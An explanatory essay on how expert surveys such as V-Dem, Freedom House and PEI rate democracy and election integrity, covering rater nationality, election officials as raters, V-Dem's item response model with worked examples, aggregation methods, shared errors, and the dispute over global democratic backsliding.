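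In 2019 Bush and Platas invited 220 specialists on Ugandan politics, including academics, journalists and staff of organisations that work on governance, to an anonymous online survey. Of these, 118 answered at least some of the questions. They later excluded 31 respondents who could not name the speaker of Uganda's parliament, which shows that a list of apparent experts can include people who lack basic knowledge of the subject. The rest answered the 25 questions that the American organisation Freedom House uses for its ratings, which add up to a maximum of 100 points.

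Ugandan experts scored their country about 11 points higher than foreign experts did, a difference of 31 per cent. The gap could have practical consequences because the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, uses a threshold of 25 points for civil liberties, which make up part of the total score. The foreign experts gave Uganda an average of 26 points for civil liberties, and the Ugandan experts gave it 34.

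Bush and Platas then studied nearly 2,300 V-Dem raters of 180 countries. After the main survey, V-Dem asks its raters to score the overall level of democracy in their main country from 0 to 100. The table gives the average difference in these scores for 2012. A positive number means the local group's scores were higher.

| Comparison | Nationals minus non-nationals | Residents minus non-residents |
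|---|---|---|
| Across all countries | +6.9 | +13.4 |
| Within the same region | +1.9 | +7.6 |
| Within the same country | −0.5 | +0.4 |

When nationals and foreigners score the same country, the average gap nearly disappears. Much of the 6.9-point gap probably reflects who rates which countries, because the share of raters who are nationals is highest in Europe, where most countries are democratic. Bush and Platas also think particular countries and regions account for the difference.

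The results are different for individual items, 71 of which Bush and Platas tested while holding country and year constant. Nationals gave significantly higher ratings on 43 items, lower ratings on 14, and similar ratings on 14. They were more favourable on 11 of the 12 election items. Nationality therefore matters for detailed questions, but these counts don't measure how much a typical score would change if the panel had more foreigners.

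The pattern also varies with wealth. Nationals gave higher overall scores than foreigners in rich countries and lower scores in poor ones, though the gap was smaller in poor countries. Uganda may therefore be an unusual case, as Bush and Platas acknowledge.

Bush and Platas found some support for three explanations of the gap. One is that the Ugandans followed more Ugandan news sources and knew more about the country's politics. These differences can't fully explain the gap, because it remained in analyses that controlled for them. Another explanation is favouritism towards one's own nation, which would fit the direction of the gap. But the two groups did not differ on Freedom House's questions about Uganda's electoral process, where one would expect favouritism to appear too.

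The remaining explanation is that the groups have different ideas of democracy. Bush and Platas tested this with short invented scenarios. In one, a man called James plans to vote for a party that has campaigned openly against the government's policies. On a scale from 0 (not free at all) to 4 (completely free), foreign experts rated this 3.3 on average and Ugandans rated it 2.5. The Ugandans rated the invented case lower than the foreign experts did but rated Uganda higher, so a lower standard of freedom does not explain their scores for Uganda. They may have filled in details from experience, such as what could happen to James after he votes.

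Bush and Platas cannot say which group was closer to the truth, since nobody knows Uganda's true score. A mixed panel therefore limits the error if either group is wrong, but it may not be more accurate than the better group alone.

### Election officials as raters

Election officials have far better access to how elections run than most experts do. Garnett and James, in *Measuring Electoral Integrity*, argue that officials have practical knowledge that academics lack. In 2016 and 2017, two teams surveyed officials with the cooperation of the authorities that employed them and promised to keep their answers confidential. The main analysis covers about 1,800 officials in 31 countries.

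The officials rated the integrity of their country's last national election at 7.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 10. They also answered ten of PEI's questions, so Garnett and James could compare the share of favourable answers from officials and from experts in each country. The correlation was 0.87 on whether rich people buy elections, 0.83 on bribery of voters and 0.69 on the registration of ineligible voters. It was only 0.39 on media bias and district boundaries, and it was too weak to distinguish from zero on the fairness of electoral laws, minorities' chances to run for office and information about voting.

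Officials and the public agreed on fewer points. Officials' views tracked the public's on three of the five questions that all three groups answered, those about bribery, the influence of the rich and the fairness of journalists. On whether the authorities had kept opposition candidates from running, the correlation between officials and the public was 0.10, compared with 0.64 between officials and experts.

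The evidence on whether officials protected their own reputations is mixed. If they did, their answers should differ from the experts' mainly on questions about their own work. Officials are often directly involved in informing voters, and their answers about this bore little relation to the experts'. But many also manage the voter register, and on that question the two groups agreed well. Senior managers, who have the most to lose from a bad verdict, rated elections no more favourably than other staff did.

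Correlations cannot rule out bias among officials, however. If officials in every country added a point to their ratings out of loyalty to their profession, the ranking of countries and the correlation would stay the same. Also, none of the ten questions concerned the vote count. Officials know more about the count than anyone else, and those who falsified it would have the strongest reason to lie.

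The most satisfied employees also rated elections about 1.1 points higher than the least satisfied, and women rated them about half a point lower than men. Garnett and James suggest that well-run authorities may have both happier staff and better elections, or that disgruntled staff may mark their employer down. They think women may notice abuses that men do not experience. A survey of insiders can therefore err in either direction, depending on who answers.

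### Fear, loyalty and pressure

Garnett and James also tested for what they call a "gagging effect", in which officials privately think badly of an election but praise it to outsiders. They reasoned that if gagging were common, officials would give better ratings where the government controls the election authority. They found instead that ratings were higher where the authority was more independent, and concluded that officials were answering honestly.

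This conclusion is too strong. Independent authorities tend to run better elections, so honest officials would rate those elections higher anyway. Gagging could hide part of that difference without reversing it, and Garnett and James concede that the two effects are hard to separate. The sample is also a problem, because a government that gags its officials is unlikely to help researchers survey them. Venezuela, Azerbaijan, Belarus and Turkmenistan are missing from the data.

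V-Dem protects its experts from pressure mainly by keeping their identities secret. It stores names separately from answers, removes identifying details from the data it publishes, and neither confirms nor denies that a particular person took part. Coppedge and colleagues give three main reasons for this. In repressive countries, taking part may be dangerous for experts and their relatives. No one can predict which countries will become repressive later. And governments have an incentive to influence the ratings, because other organisations use V-Dem's data in assessments that can affect a country's status. Only experts who rate historical periods, such as the years before 1900, may choose to be named.

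Secrecy prevents readers from checking whether a panel was well chosen. Even Bush and Platas, who had access to raters' nationalities, could not obtain their ages, genders or levels of education, so they could not test whether national and foreign raters also differed in those ways. Secrecy protects raters from reprisals, but it doesn't remove fear altogether, because raters have to trust it before they will answer honestly.

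There is some indirect evidence that fear doesn't greatly inflate V-Dem's scores. Bush and Platas found that in staunchly authoritarian countries, national experts were, if anything, more critical than foreign ones, which would be unlikely if many of them were flattering the regime. But V-Dem screens out people close to the government and counts citizens in exile as nationals, so its national experts may include more of a regime's opponents than a random sample of local experts would.

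In their 2019 study of reliability, Marquardt and colleagues suspected that experts in autocracies and employees of public universities might be less reliable because governments have more power over them, but they found no consistent difference. But their measure can only detect raters who differ from their peers. If most of a country's raters leave out the same forbidden subject, they will agree with one another and look reliable.

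Even suspected pressure on experts can affect how far people trust their ratings. Bush and Platas asked a separate group of aid officials, staff of international organisations and similar users how far they trusted three ratings of Uganda. Foreign users trusted the ratings by Freedom House and by foreign experts significantly more than the one by Ugandan experts, and many mentioned bias among the Ugandan experts or pressure on them. Ugandan users trusted the Ugandan experts more than Freedom House. Users who preferred the Ugandan experts' rating said those experts understood the context and lived with the conditions they were rating.

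## Combining ratings into a score

Researchers have to combine a panel's ratings of each case into one score. Most expert surveys in political science, including PEI, use the average. Readers can easily check an average, but it relies on assumptions that are often false. Marquardt and Pemstein (2018), in *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data*, name two: all the experts are equally reliable, and they all understand the answer scale in the same way.

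### Where the average goes wrong

Suppose two experts, Anna and Ben, rate a country on a survey item with four answer categories, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). They have the same impression of the country, and both would put it at 0.2 on a continuous scale where 0 is roughly the middle and higher is better. But they have to choose a category, and they draw the lines between categories in different places.

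| Expert | Line between 1 and 2 | Line between 2 and 3 | Line between 3 and 4 | Answer for 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Ben | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

Researchers call these lines thresholds. They use the term differential item functioning when raters perceive the same condition but choose different answers because their thresholds differ.

The average of the two answers is 2.5. Averaging does no harm if every country has one expert like Anna and one like Ben. But a country with two experts like Anna would score 3, and an equally good country with two like Ben would score 2. If Anna left the panel and someone as strict as Ben replaced her, the country's score would fall from 2.5 to 2 even though nothing in the country had changed.

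An average also treats the steps between categories as equal, counting each as one point. Coppedge and colleagues use V-Dem's item on election violence by people outside the government to show why this is wrong. The top two levels differ by a few isolated incidents in which nobody died. The difference between the bottom two is roughly that between a few deaths and many deaths or displaced people.

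Finally, averaging discards information that the disagreement between Anna and Ben could give someone who knew their thresholds. Anna's 3 means her impression lies between 0 and 1, and Ben's 2 means his lies between −0.5 and 0.5. If they have the same impression, it must lie between 0 and 0.5, which is a narrower range than either answer gives alone.

### V-Dem's model step by step

V-Dem uses an item response model, a statistical model from educational testing. In an exam, the model estimates each student's ability from their answers, allowing for some questions being harder than others. In V-Dem's version, a country's condition replaces the student's ability, and the raters replace the questions.

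The model starts with what a rater perceives. Pemstein and colleagues write this as:

ỹ = z + e

Here z is the true value of the condition in one country at one time, e is the rater's error, and ỹ is the value the rater perceives. Researchers cannot observe any of the three. Each rater's errors have a typical size, σ (sigma), which is larger for a rater who guesses than for one who is careful and well informed.

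The rater then turns the perceived value into an answer by comparing it with a set of thresholds. With four categories, there are three thresholds, τ₁, τ₂ and τ₃ (tau). The rater chooses category k if the perceived value is above τₖ₋₁ but not above τₖ. Category 1 covers every value up to τ₁, and category 4 covers every value above τ₃.

These two steps give the probability of each answer:

probability of category k = F((τₖ − z) ÷ σ) − F((τₖ₋₁ − z) ÷ σ)

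F gives the share of errors below a given value. If errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), F(0) is 0.5 because half of all errors are below zero. The first term is the probability that the rater perceives a value below the category's upper threshold. The second term subtracts the probability that this value is also below the lower threshold.

Suppose the country's true value is 0.2 and σ is 0.5 for both experts. Anna's probability of answering 3 is:

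F((1 − 0.2) ÷ 0.5) − F((0 − 0.2) ÷ 0.5) = F(1.6) − F(−0.4) = 0.945 − 0.345 = 0.60

Ben's probability of answering 2 is:

F((0.5 − 0.2) ÷ 0.5) − F((−0.5 − 0.2) ÷ 0.5) = F(0.6) − F(−1.4) = 0.726 − 0.081 = 0.645

The same calculation for every category gives:

| Answer | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 8.1% |
| 2 | 33.6% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 60.1% | 27.0% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 0.5% |

Even with moderate errors, Anna would answer 2 about a third of the time. If her σ were 2, she would answer 3 only about 20 per cent of the time and would be more likely to choose either 1 or 4. Her answer would then be very weak evidence about the country.

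In practice, researchers know the answers and want to find the true value, z, so they use the formula in reverse. They calculate how probable the observed answers would be for each possible z. For Anna's 3 and Ben's 2, the probability of getting both answers is 0.39 if z is 0.2, but only 0.08 if z is 1. It is highest when z is 0.25, which is close to the true value.

This calculation assumed that the thresholds and error sizes were known. V-Dem has to estimate them and the scores together from the same answers. It can because most raters cover many years. If Ben answers one category below Anna in almost every year, the model attributes the gap to his stricter thresholds. If he is sometimes above her and sometimes below, with no pattern, the model attributes the differences to random error.

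For each item, V-Dem generates 1,800 sets of plausible values for the unknown quantities. The published score for a country and year is the median of its 1,800 values, and V-Dem also gives a range that contains 68 per cent of them. V-Dem runs the model separately for over 200 items, and each run takes between a few hours and several days. It also converts the scores back to the original answer scale to make them easier to read. Pemstein and colleagues warn that this conversion can distort distances, so the step from 1.0 to 1.5 may not equal the step from 1.5 to 2.0.

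### Giving reliable raters more weight

The model gives each rater a weight, β (beta), which equals 1 ÷ σ. A rater who makes small errors gets a large weight, and one whose answers are mostly noise gets a weight close to zero. If the perceived values were known, the best estimate of the score would be:

score = (starting estimate + sum of each β × ỹ) ÷ (1 + sum of the βs)

The starting estimate counts as much as one rater with a weight of 1. Suppose the estimate is 0.5, two experts perceive a value of 1, and a third perceives −1. If each expert has a weight of 1.5, the score is 0.36. If the first two have weights of 2 and the third has a weight of 0.5, the score rises to 0.73.

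V-Dem has no record of the true values to set these weights by, so its model gives more weight to raters whose answers rise and fall with those of others who rated the same cases. Marquardt and Pemstein explain that this assumes the average expert is unbiased once the model has adjusted for raters' different thresholds. Raters whose answers move in the opposite direction from most others' get a weight near zero.

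This is a sensible way to deal with carelessness, but it can also penalise an expert who is the only one to know of a fraud. If officials falsified the count in three of a country's ten elections and only she gives those three a 1, the model will tend to treat her low ratings as errors and reduce her weight for all ten.

She might do no better if officials had falsified all ten counts and she had answered 1 every time. The model would then tend to treat her as a strict rater and set her thresholds higher than her colleagues', so much of what she knew would be lost from the score. Some of it would remain, because the model limits how far one rater's thresholds can depart from those of others rating the same country. But no one can tell from the ratings alone whether a pessimist is strict, careless or better informed.

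Marquardt and Pemstein would prefer to guard against shared errors by choosing experts who are unbiased or whose biases differ, but they concede that this is hard to do and to check.

V-Dem also compares each expert's new ratings with predictions based on that expert's earlier ratings and those of other experts. According to Coppedge and colleagues, staff typically examine fewer than 1 per cent of the 1,200 to 1,700 active experts for sudden changes in their ratings. Over the years they have considered corrective action in only a handful of cases. An expert who disagrees with the rest is therefore unlikely to be removed from the data, though the model may give her ratings less weight.

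### Years in which nothing changes

Estimating reliability from agreement can overstate it in countries where little changes. Suppose five experts on a Nordic country all give it the top rating on political killings for each of 70 years. Their 350 ratings would agree perfectly, making the experts look extremely reliable, but each expert probably made a single judgment about the whole period. V-Dem's online survey lets experts apply one rating to many years by dragging the mouse.

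V-Dem therefore merges any stretch of years in which no expert changes a rating and counts it as one observation. The 350 ratings become five. This widens the estimated margins of error. Pemstein and colleagues think it probably makes them too wide, since some experts may have considered each decade separately, but they preferred that to making them too narrow. Merging also gives more influence to experts who rate several countries, which helps when comparing countries.

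The method involves some guesswork. If an expert rated only the last ten years of a 70-year period, and the other experts' ratings did not change during that period, the model treats the expert's rating as a judgment on all 70 years. This assumes the expert would have agreed that nothing changed.

V-Dem's researchers also tried models in which each year's score depends on the previous year's. Such models can reduce uncertainty because institutions usually change slowly, but they smooth over sudden breaks. Every expert put Germany in the worst category for political killings during the Holocaust, but the estimates for those years were well above that category because the country scored highly after the war. The researchers tried treating years with sharp changes separately, but they found the cut-offs for what counted as a sharp change arbitrary and abandoned the approach.

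### Linking the scales of different countries

Experts on the same country typically rate the same century or more of its history, so the model can compare their thresholds well. Comparing thresholds between countries is harder because most experts rate only one country. If all the experts on one country were as strict as Ben and all those on another were as lenient as Anna, we couldn't tell from their ratings alone. V-Dem therefore collects three kinds of ratings that link the countries.

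| Link | What the experts rate | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge coding | A further country over a long period, from 1900 or 2005 to the present | About 600 experts, who rate 2.5 countries each on average |
| Lateral coding | Several further countries on a single date, 1 January 2012 | 350 experts, who cover 5.5 countries each on average |
| Anchoring vignettes | Short descriptions of invented cases | In V-Dem's surveys since 2015/2016 |

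A bridge coder is useful because the same person's thresholds apply to the ratings of two countries. If Ben gives his own country a 2 and a neighbour a 3, and the neighbour's own experts also give it a 3, the ratings give the model some information about how his standards compare with theirs. Because the model can also compare Ben's thresholds with his colleagues', it can extend the comparison to them. Coppedge and colleagues put the number of bridge coders at about 600 in one passage and about 700 in another. Either way, they are a small minority of V-Dem's experts, many of whom do not feel able to judge a second country.

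V-Dem has some experts, called bridge coders, rate more than one country, and it has changed which countries it asks them to add. At first it encouraged them to pick a familiar country with a very different history from their own, because varied ratings give more information about an expert's thresholds. It now asks them to rate countries that have few bridge coders.

Lateral coding takes less time and links more countries, but it introduced a new error. Some lateral coders saw a country quite differently from its regular experts, and because they rated it for only one year, its score could jump that year and then return to its old level. V-Dem now uses their ratings only to estimate thresholds and reliability, not the country's score. To do this, it enters the regular experts' ratings for that year twice, once for the score and once for comparison with the lateral coders. Pemstein and colleagues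 concede that leaving lateral coders out of the score makes it less accurate in principle, because even raters with less expertise add information. They would have preferred to have lateral coders rate every year, but that would have taken too much of the coders' time.

Vignettes don't require raters to know a second country, because the description contains all the information they need. A vignette about political killings might describe a country in which police killed two opposition organisers in one year and prosecutors charged the officers. If Anna answers 3 and Ben answers 2, the difference cannot come from what they have read or heard about the case. V-Dem tries to write vignettes that fall near the line between two answer categories, where a strict and a lenient rater are most likely to give different answers.

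The first round, in 2015/2016, had 116 vignettes for 31 items, and 599 experts from 94 countries took part. Later rounds covered almost all items. Rating the vignettes is optional, but response rates among returning experts have often approached 80 per cent. When experts disagree about which of several vignettes describes the better situation, V-Dem concludes that the texts are poor and writes new ones. It replaced about a fifth of the vignettes in 2018 for this reason.

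Vignettes work only if experts judge invented cases by the same standards as real ones. This may not hold, since the Ugandan experts were stricter than foreign experts about an invented voter but more generous about Uganda itself.

### Starting assumptions and the Netherlands

When the ratings contain too little information, the result depends on the model's starting assumptions, called priors. V-Dem's model has priors for both thresholds and scores.

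The model assumes that each expert's thresholds lie close to the average for experts on the same country, and that each country's average lies close to a world average. If an expert has only rated a peaceful country and never used the lowest categories, the model can therefore estimate her lower thresholds from those of her colleagues. The limits on how far thresholds may spread are somewhat arbitrary. Pemstein and colleagues chose them after experiments and discussions about what differences were plausible.

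Models of this type usually start every case's score at 0, the middle of the scale, and let the ratings move it. This worked badly for northern European countries, whose experts gave perfect marks year after year. Their scores shrank towards the middle because there were few links to other countries and little variation from which to estimate thresholds. V-Dem now starts each score from the experts' average answer, weighted by the confidence they reported in each rating and rescaled to be comparable across all cases.

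Pemstein and colleagues say the model starts by assuming that all experts use the scale in the same way, and departs from that assumption where the ratings clearly contradict it. For a country with few links to others, the model may therefore leave differences in experts' standards uncorrected. The country's score will then depend heavily on the plain average that the model was meant to improve on.

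Ratings of political killings in the Netherlands from 1900 to 2014 show how these choices affect the scores. With the plain average, the margins of error were so wide that those for the Nazi occupation overlapped with those for every other period. They were wide even for 1960 to 2012, when most scholars would agree that the country had at most a few isolated killings. The item response model clearly separated the occupation from the rest of the century, whichever prior it used.

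The prior, which is the model's starting estimate, affected the scores for the peaceful years. When the prior was 0 for every case, it pulled the Dutch scores towards the middle. The score for 2013–2014 fell below that of the preceding years, even though 2013–2014 was the only period in which all the raters agreed that there were no political killings. This was probably because fewer raters covered those two years. With five raters who each have a weight of 1, the prior accounts for a sixth of the score, but with two it accounts for a third. When the prior was the experts' average answer, 2013–2014 had the highest score of any period, though with more uncertainty than before.

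Pemstein and colleagues could tell which result was better because the history of the Netherlands is well known. When officials have successfully hidden a condition, researchers lack the knowledge they would need to judge whether a prior produced the right score.

V-Dem also adjusts its starting estimates to account for experts who cover different periods. Historians who rated the years before 1900 also rated the first two decades of the twentieth century, and many gave higher marks for those decades than other experts did, probably because they were used to worse conditions and had lower standards. V-Dem adjusts their ratings by the average gap when it calculates the starting estimate. It makes a similar adjustment for some experts who joined later and rated only the years since 2005. Newer recruits also rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000, which encourages them to judge the present against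 the whole century.

### Comparing the methods

Marquardt and Pemstein simulated data so that they could compare the methods against known true values. They took V-Dem's item on political killings, treated the experts' average for each country and year as the truth, and generated new ratings from it. The simulated experts covered the same countries and years as the real ones. Across 21 versions of the data, the experts differed by varying amounts in reliability and thresholds. In the worst versions, about 18 per cent of the experts tended to give higher ratings when conditions got worse.

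Marquardt and Pemstein then tried to recover the true values with the plain average and six item response models. They also tested Aldrich–McKelvey scaling, which researchers have used to adjust data from the Chapel Hill survey. It assumes that each expert's scale may be shifted up or down and stretched or compressed, but that all experts see the relative distances between positions the same way.

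The item response models did about as well as averaging the ratings when the simulated experts had similar reliability and thresholds, but the models that estimated each expert's reliability did much better when the experts differed greatly. Models with separate thresholds for each expert, like V-Dem's, were usually the best choice. A simpler model, which moves all of an expert's thresholds by the same amount, did better when some experts were extremely strict or lenient across the whole scale. Aldrich–McKelvey scaling almost always did worse than item response models that allowed experts to differ in both reliability and thresholds.

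The item response models were still more accurate than the average when Marquardt and Pemstein removed all the links between countries. V-Dem may still need the links, because a method that is more accurate than the average can still be wrong about how two countries compare.

With the real ratings, the choice of method made less difference to the overall results. Scores from the plain average correlated with those from the item response models at between 0.89 and 0.99. The methods agreed less closely on cases with fewer than five experts, so the choice matters more for small panels.

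In the simulations, experts on the same country could share a strict or lenient standard, but their errors were otherwise independent. The tests therefore show that the model works well on the problems it was built to solve, but they cannot show how it would perform if most of a panel believed the same false report. Marquardt and Pemstein also helped develop V-Dem's model, although they published their simulation materials so that others can repeat the tests.

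Lindstädt, Proksch and Slapin (2018), in *When Experts Disagree*, propose using the median or the most common answer instead of the average, because experts can err in only one direction at the ends of a scale, which pulls the average toward the middle. If a party's true position is 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, five experts might answer 10, 10, 10, 8 and 7. The average is 9, but the median and the most common answer are both 10. Recruiting more experts makes the average steadier but doesn't remove this bias.

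In their simulation, which had 100 parties spread evenly across the scale and between 5 and 20 experts, the median recovered the true positions almost perfectly, and the average did worse. They also found that replacing the average with the median or the most common answer in the Chapel Hill survey changed the order of at least two parties in 20 to 50 per cent of countries, depending on the year and the topic.

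The choice also affected a published finding that citizens change their views of parties' positions on Europe in line with the shifts that experts perceive. When Lindstädt and colleagues repeated the analysis, the estimated effect fell to 57 per cent of its original size with medians and to 41 per cent with the most common answer. Neither result was statistically significant.

One of their examples raises a problem that no method of combining ratings can solve. Experts placed the French National Front almost everywhere on the economic left–right scale, with clusters near both ends. The average put the party on the centre-right, where few experts had placed it. Lindstädt and colleagues suggest that experts may disagree in such cases because a far-right party can favour subsidies and state intervention, which some experts count as left-wing. If so, the experts were answering different questions,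 and researchers should probably split the item in two.

*Estimating latent traits from expert surveys* (Marquardt and Pemstein, 2021) repeated the comparison under several assumptions about how experts turn perceptions into ratings. The median performed poorly under most of them. The average did about as well as the more complex models when experts made few errors, but when they made many, models that assume experts on the same country have similar standards did best. This was true of both item response models and Aldrich–McKelvey scaling, so grouping experts by country seems to matter more than the choice between the two. However, the margins of error from item response models were often more likely to include the true value.

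V-Dem's model also addresses Lindstädt and colleagues' concern about the ends of the scale. Its top category has no upper limit, so an expert who answers 4 may perceive any value above the highest threshold, and the model can place a country well above it.

### The weaknesses V-Dem admits

The main weakness is that V-Dem still has too few links between countries. In the 2016 data that Marquardt and Pemstein used, the typical country was linked to 22 others through shared experts. But many of these links came from lateral coders, who had rated only one year. For 18 per cent of observations, none of the experts had rated another country, and for a further 27 per cent they had rated only one.

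V-Dem has since added vignettes and more bridge coders. Even so, one to three countries per item have no connection to the rest, and Coppedge and colleagues report that bridge coding alone does not make countries fully comparable. Pemstein and colleagues also say they cannot rule out problems with comparisons between countries, but they think their scores are at least as comparable across countries as plain averages are, and often much more so.

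A small difference between two countries on one item therefore deserves more caution than a change of the same size within one country. For changes over time, Pemstein and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that readers can be reasonably confident the condition changed if the two 68 per cent ranges do not overlap. A better method is to calculate the probability of a change from the 1,800 sets of plausible values.

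The model also assumes that an expert uses the same thresholds for every country she rates, but a bridge coder may be stricter with one country than with another. This is a serious problem because the method relies on bridge coders to connect the scales.

Pemstein and colleagues are considering whether to ask experts to compare pairs of cases. An expert who cannot say whether political killings in a neighbouring country were "frequent" or "occasional" may still know that they were more common there than at home. Such comparisons could provide many more links and would not depend on where each expert draws the line between two categories.

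They would not help with errors shared by most experts on a country. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that their model "largely assumes away" systematic biases other than differences in experts' thresholds.

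## Errors that experts share

If most of a panel believes the same false report, neither a larger panel nor a better statistical model will correct the score. A short derivation shows how much these shared errors reduce accuracy. They are hard to detect, as political scientists have found in a dispute over whether democracy has declined around the world or experts have only become gloomier about it.

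### The limit on averaging

As before, each expert's rating is the latent condition, plus an error that the whole panel shares, plus an individual error. Let b² be the variance of the shared error and s² the variance of each individual error. (Variance is the average squared error, and its square root is the typical size of an error.) Assume that the individual errors are independent of one another and of the shared error. The average of n ratings is then:

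average = latent condition + shared error + (sum of individual errors ÷ n)

The shared error is part of every rating, so adding up n ratings gives n times the shared error, and dividing by n gives it back unchanged. The individual errors partly cancel. Their sum has a variance of n × s², and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n², which leaves s² ÷ n. The two parts together give:

error variance of the average = b² + s² ÷ n

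Suppose s is 1 and b is 0.5, so the shared error is typically half the size of an individual one.

| Raters | Error variance | Typical error | Typical error with no shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| 500 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

The error variance never falls below 0.25, however many experts join. Any two raters' errors have a correlation of 0.2 in this example, so even an unlimited panel is only as accurate as five raters with independent errors. Halving the shared error would help more than adding raters. If b fell from 0.5 to 0.25, five raters would have an error variance of 0.26, slightly less than fifty raters have with b at 0.5.

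The last column shows the margin of error a researcher would calculate from the raters' disagreement alone. With fifty raters, the researcher would expect an error of 0.14, but the real error would be 0.52. A larger panel therefore makes the score more accurate but the calculated margin of error more misleading.

Some comparisons remain accurate when experts share an error. If all experts rate all countries half a point too low, the ranking of countries is still right. If the experts on one country make the same error every year, the trend in its ratings is also right, but it becomes wrong if the error changes over time.

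### When every rater becomes stricter

The shared error can change if all raters' thresholds move together. In V-Dem's model, the probability of each answer depends on the distance between the country's condition and the rater's thresholds. A 0.5 fall in the condition changes these distances in the same way as a 0.5 rise in every threshold with the condition unchanged.

Anna, from the example in the last section, has thresholds of −1, 0 and 1 and a typical error of 0.5. When she rates a country whose true value is 0.2, she has a 60 per cent chance of answering 3. If the country declines to −0.3, that chance falls to 27 per cent. It also falls to 27 per cent if the country stays at 0.2 but Anna becomes stricter and her thresholds rise to −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The probabilities of her other answers are also the same in both cases.

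If only Anna became stricter, the model could compare her ratings with those of colleagues whose standards had stayed the same. But if all the experts became stricter by the same amount, their ratings would look exactly as they would after a real decline. V-Dem's model assumes that each expert's standards stay constant over the years, so it counts the whole change as a decline in the country.

Only evidence from outside the ratings can distinguish the two possibilities. If experts scored the same invented case in 2016 and again in 2026, for example, a lower score the second time would suggest they had become stricter. But the comparison would not show whether what they had heard about real countries had changed.

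### The case against a global decline

V-Dem reported in 2023 that the level of democracy the average person in the world experienced had fallen back to where it was in 1986. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) questions whether the evidence supports such claims. Little and Meng first posted the paper in January 2023, and *PS: Political Science & Politics* published the final version in April 2024 with several replies.

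Little and Meng call a measure objective if several qualified people with the necessary information would reach the same answer. The share of adults with the right to vote is objective in this sense, but whether an election was "free and fair" is not, because informed people can disagree about what counts as a fundamental flaw. Little and Meng tracked objective measures relevant to democracy from 1980, or from the first year with data, to about 2020.

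| Countable fact | Trend |
|---|---|
| The ruling party loses an election | More frequent from 1980 to 2000, no clear pattern since |
| Winners' share of votes or seats | Generally falling |
| Several parties can compete (index from 0 to 1) | From about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s, stable since |
| Constitutional term limits | More common after the Cold War, flat in recent decades |
| Leaders' attempts to evade term limits | No clear trend from 2000 to 2018 |
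| Journalists in jail for their work | Rising since about 2000 |
| Journalists murdered for their work | Falling since about 2008 |

The number of journalists in jail was the first indicator to show a clearly bad trend over the last decade. Little and Meng examine term limits using a dataset of 234 cases in which a leader reached the end of a final term. Leaders seriously tried to stay on in 60 of these cases and succeeded in 34, but such attempts did not become more frequent.

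Little and Meng then combined twelve indicators into one index. It rose steeply at the end of the Cold War, continued to rise slowly after 2000, and in 2020 was still close to its highest level. The average scores of V-Dem and Freedom House declined modestly over the last decade of the period. When Little and Meng weighted countries by population, their index also fell from about 2018, but most of that drop disappeared when they left out India and China.

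The gap between the two kinds of measure is therefore real but small. Little and Meng quote the political scientist Svend-Erik Skaaning, who called the decline in the expert scores minuscule and well within V-Dem's margins of error. They acknowledge that democracy has declined in particular countries, such as Hungary and Venezuela.

### Stricter raters or subtler rulers

Little and Meng consider two explanations for the gap. One is that experts' shared error has changed. In their formal model, all raters receive a common shock to their information, such as heavier news coverage of attacks on democracy. This gives:

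change in average score = real change + change in the common shock

They suggest several reasons why such a shock might have grown. Mobile phones and social media make misconduct easier to discover and publicise, so experts may hear about more of it even if rulers behave as before. Experts may also now judge the same act more harshly. Many experts live in the United States, and worries about democracy there may have made them more inclined to see decline abroad. The people most worried about democracy may also be the most willing to spend time coding it.

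In support, Little and Meng show that coverage has grown. In a dataset of reported attacks on democracy, the number of events per affected country more than doubled between 2000 and 2018. New York Times articles mentioning democratic backsliding or erosion also became much more common during the 2010s. Coverage grew faster than expert scores fell, and Little and Meng infer that heavier coverage explains at least part of the decline in scores. This evidence is circumstantial, since it doesn't show that the additional bad news changed experts' ratings.

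The other explanation is that rulers have become subtler. A president who once stuffed ballot boxes might now arrange for friends to buy the television stations. The countable facts would not show this, but an expert on the country might notice it.

Little and Meng doubt that a shift to subtler methods can explain the whole gap. If rulers switched because the penalties for blatant violations had risen, they should also have committed fewer violations overall. If rulers had become better at subtle manipulation, they should be winning more elections, and by larger margins, but they are not.

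However, election results also depend on how popular a government is. Suppose fair elections would have removed a third of incumbents in 2005 and half in 2020, because those in office in 2020 had governed worse. If manipulation saved no incumbents in 2005 and a sixth of all incumbents in 2020, a third would have lost in both years even though elections had become less fair. Little and Meng accept that something like this could have happened, but they know of no evidence that it did.

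### V-Dem's defence

Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024), a team that includes leaders of V-Dem, defend expert ratings in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They argue that Little and Meng draw too sharp a line between objective and subjective data, because coding facts also requires judgement. One of Little and Meng's sources is the National Elections Across Democracy and Autocracy dataset. When two of its coders handled the same elections, they agreed in 83 per cent of cases on average, and in only 58 per cent on the most difficult item.

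They also argue that a measure can be badly biased even when everyone agrees on it. Their deliberately silly example is a rule that a country is democratic if it has "democratic" in its name. Any two people would apply the rule the same way, and both would count North Korea as a democracy.

The bias in a measure based on countable facts can also change over time. Researchers have looked for fraud in the digits of election results, because officials who invent figures tend to repeat the same digit. Once researchers discuss the pattern in public, officials can randomise the digits, and the test becomes less and less useful. Little and Meng's indicators may have the same weakness if rulers have learned to avoid whatever outsiders count.

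Several of the indicators also make a perfect score easy to get. One index of competition gives a legislature the top mark as long as the largest party holds less than 75 per cent of the seats. If a ruling party raised its share from 55 to 74 per cent by taking over the news media, its country would keep the top mark.

The combined index gives odd results for some countries. China has a perfect 1.00 from 1982 to 2017, including 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Only four of the twelve indicators have data for China, and all four are easy to satisfy. Turkey gets its highest score, 0.95, for 1980, when the army seized power.

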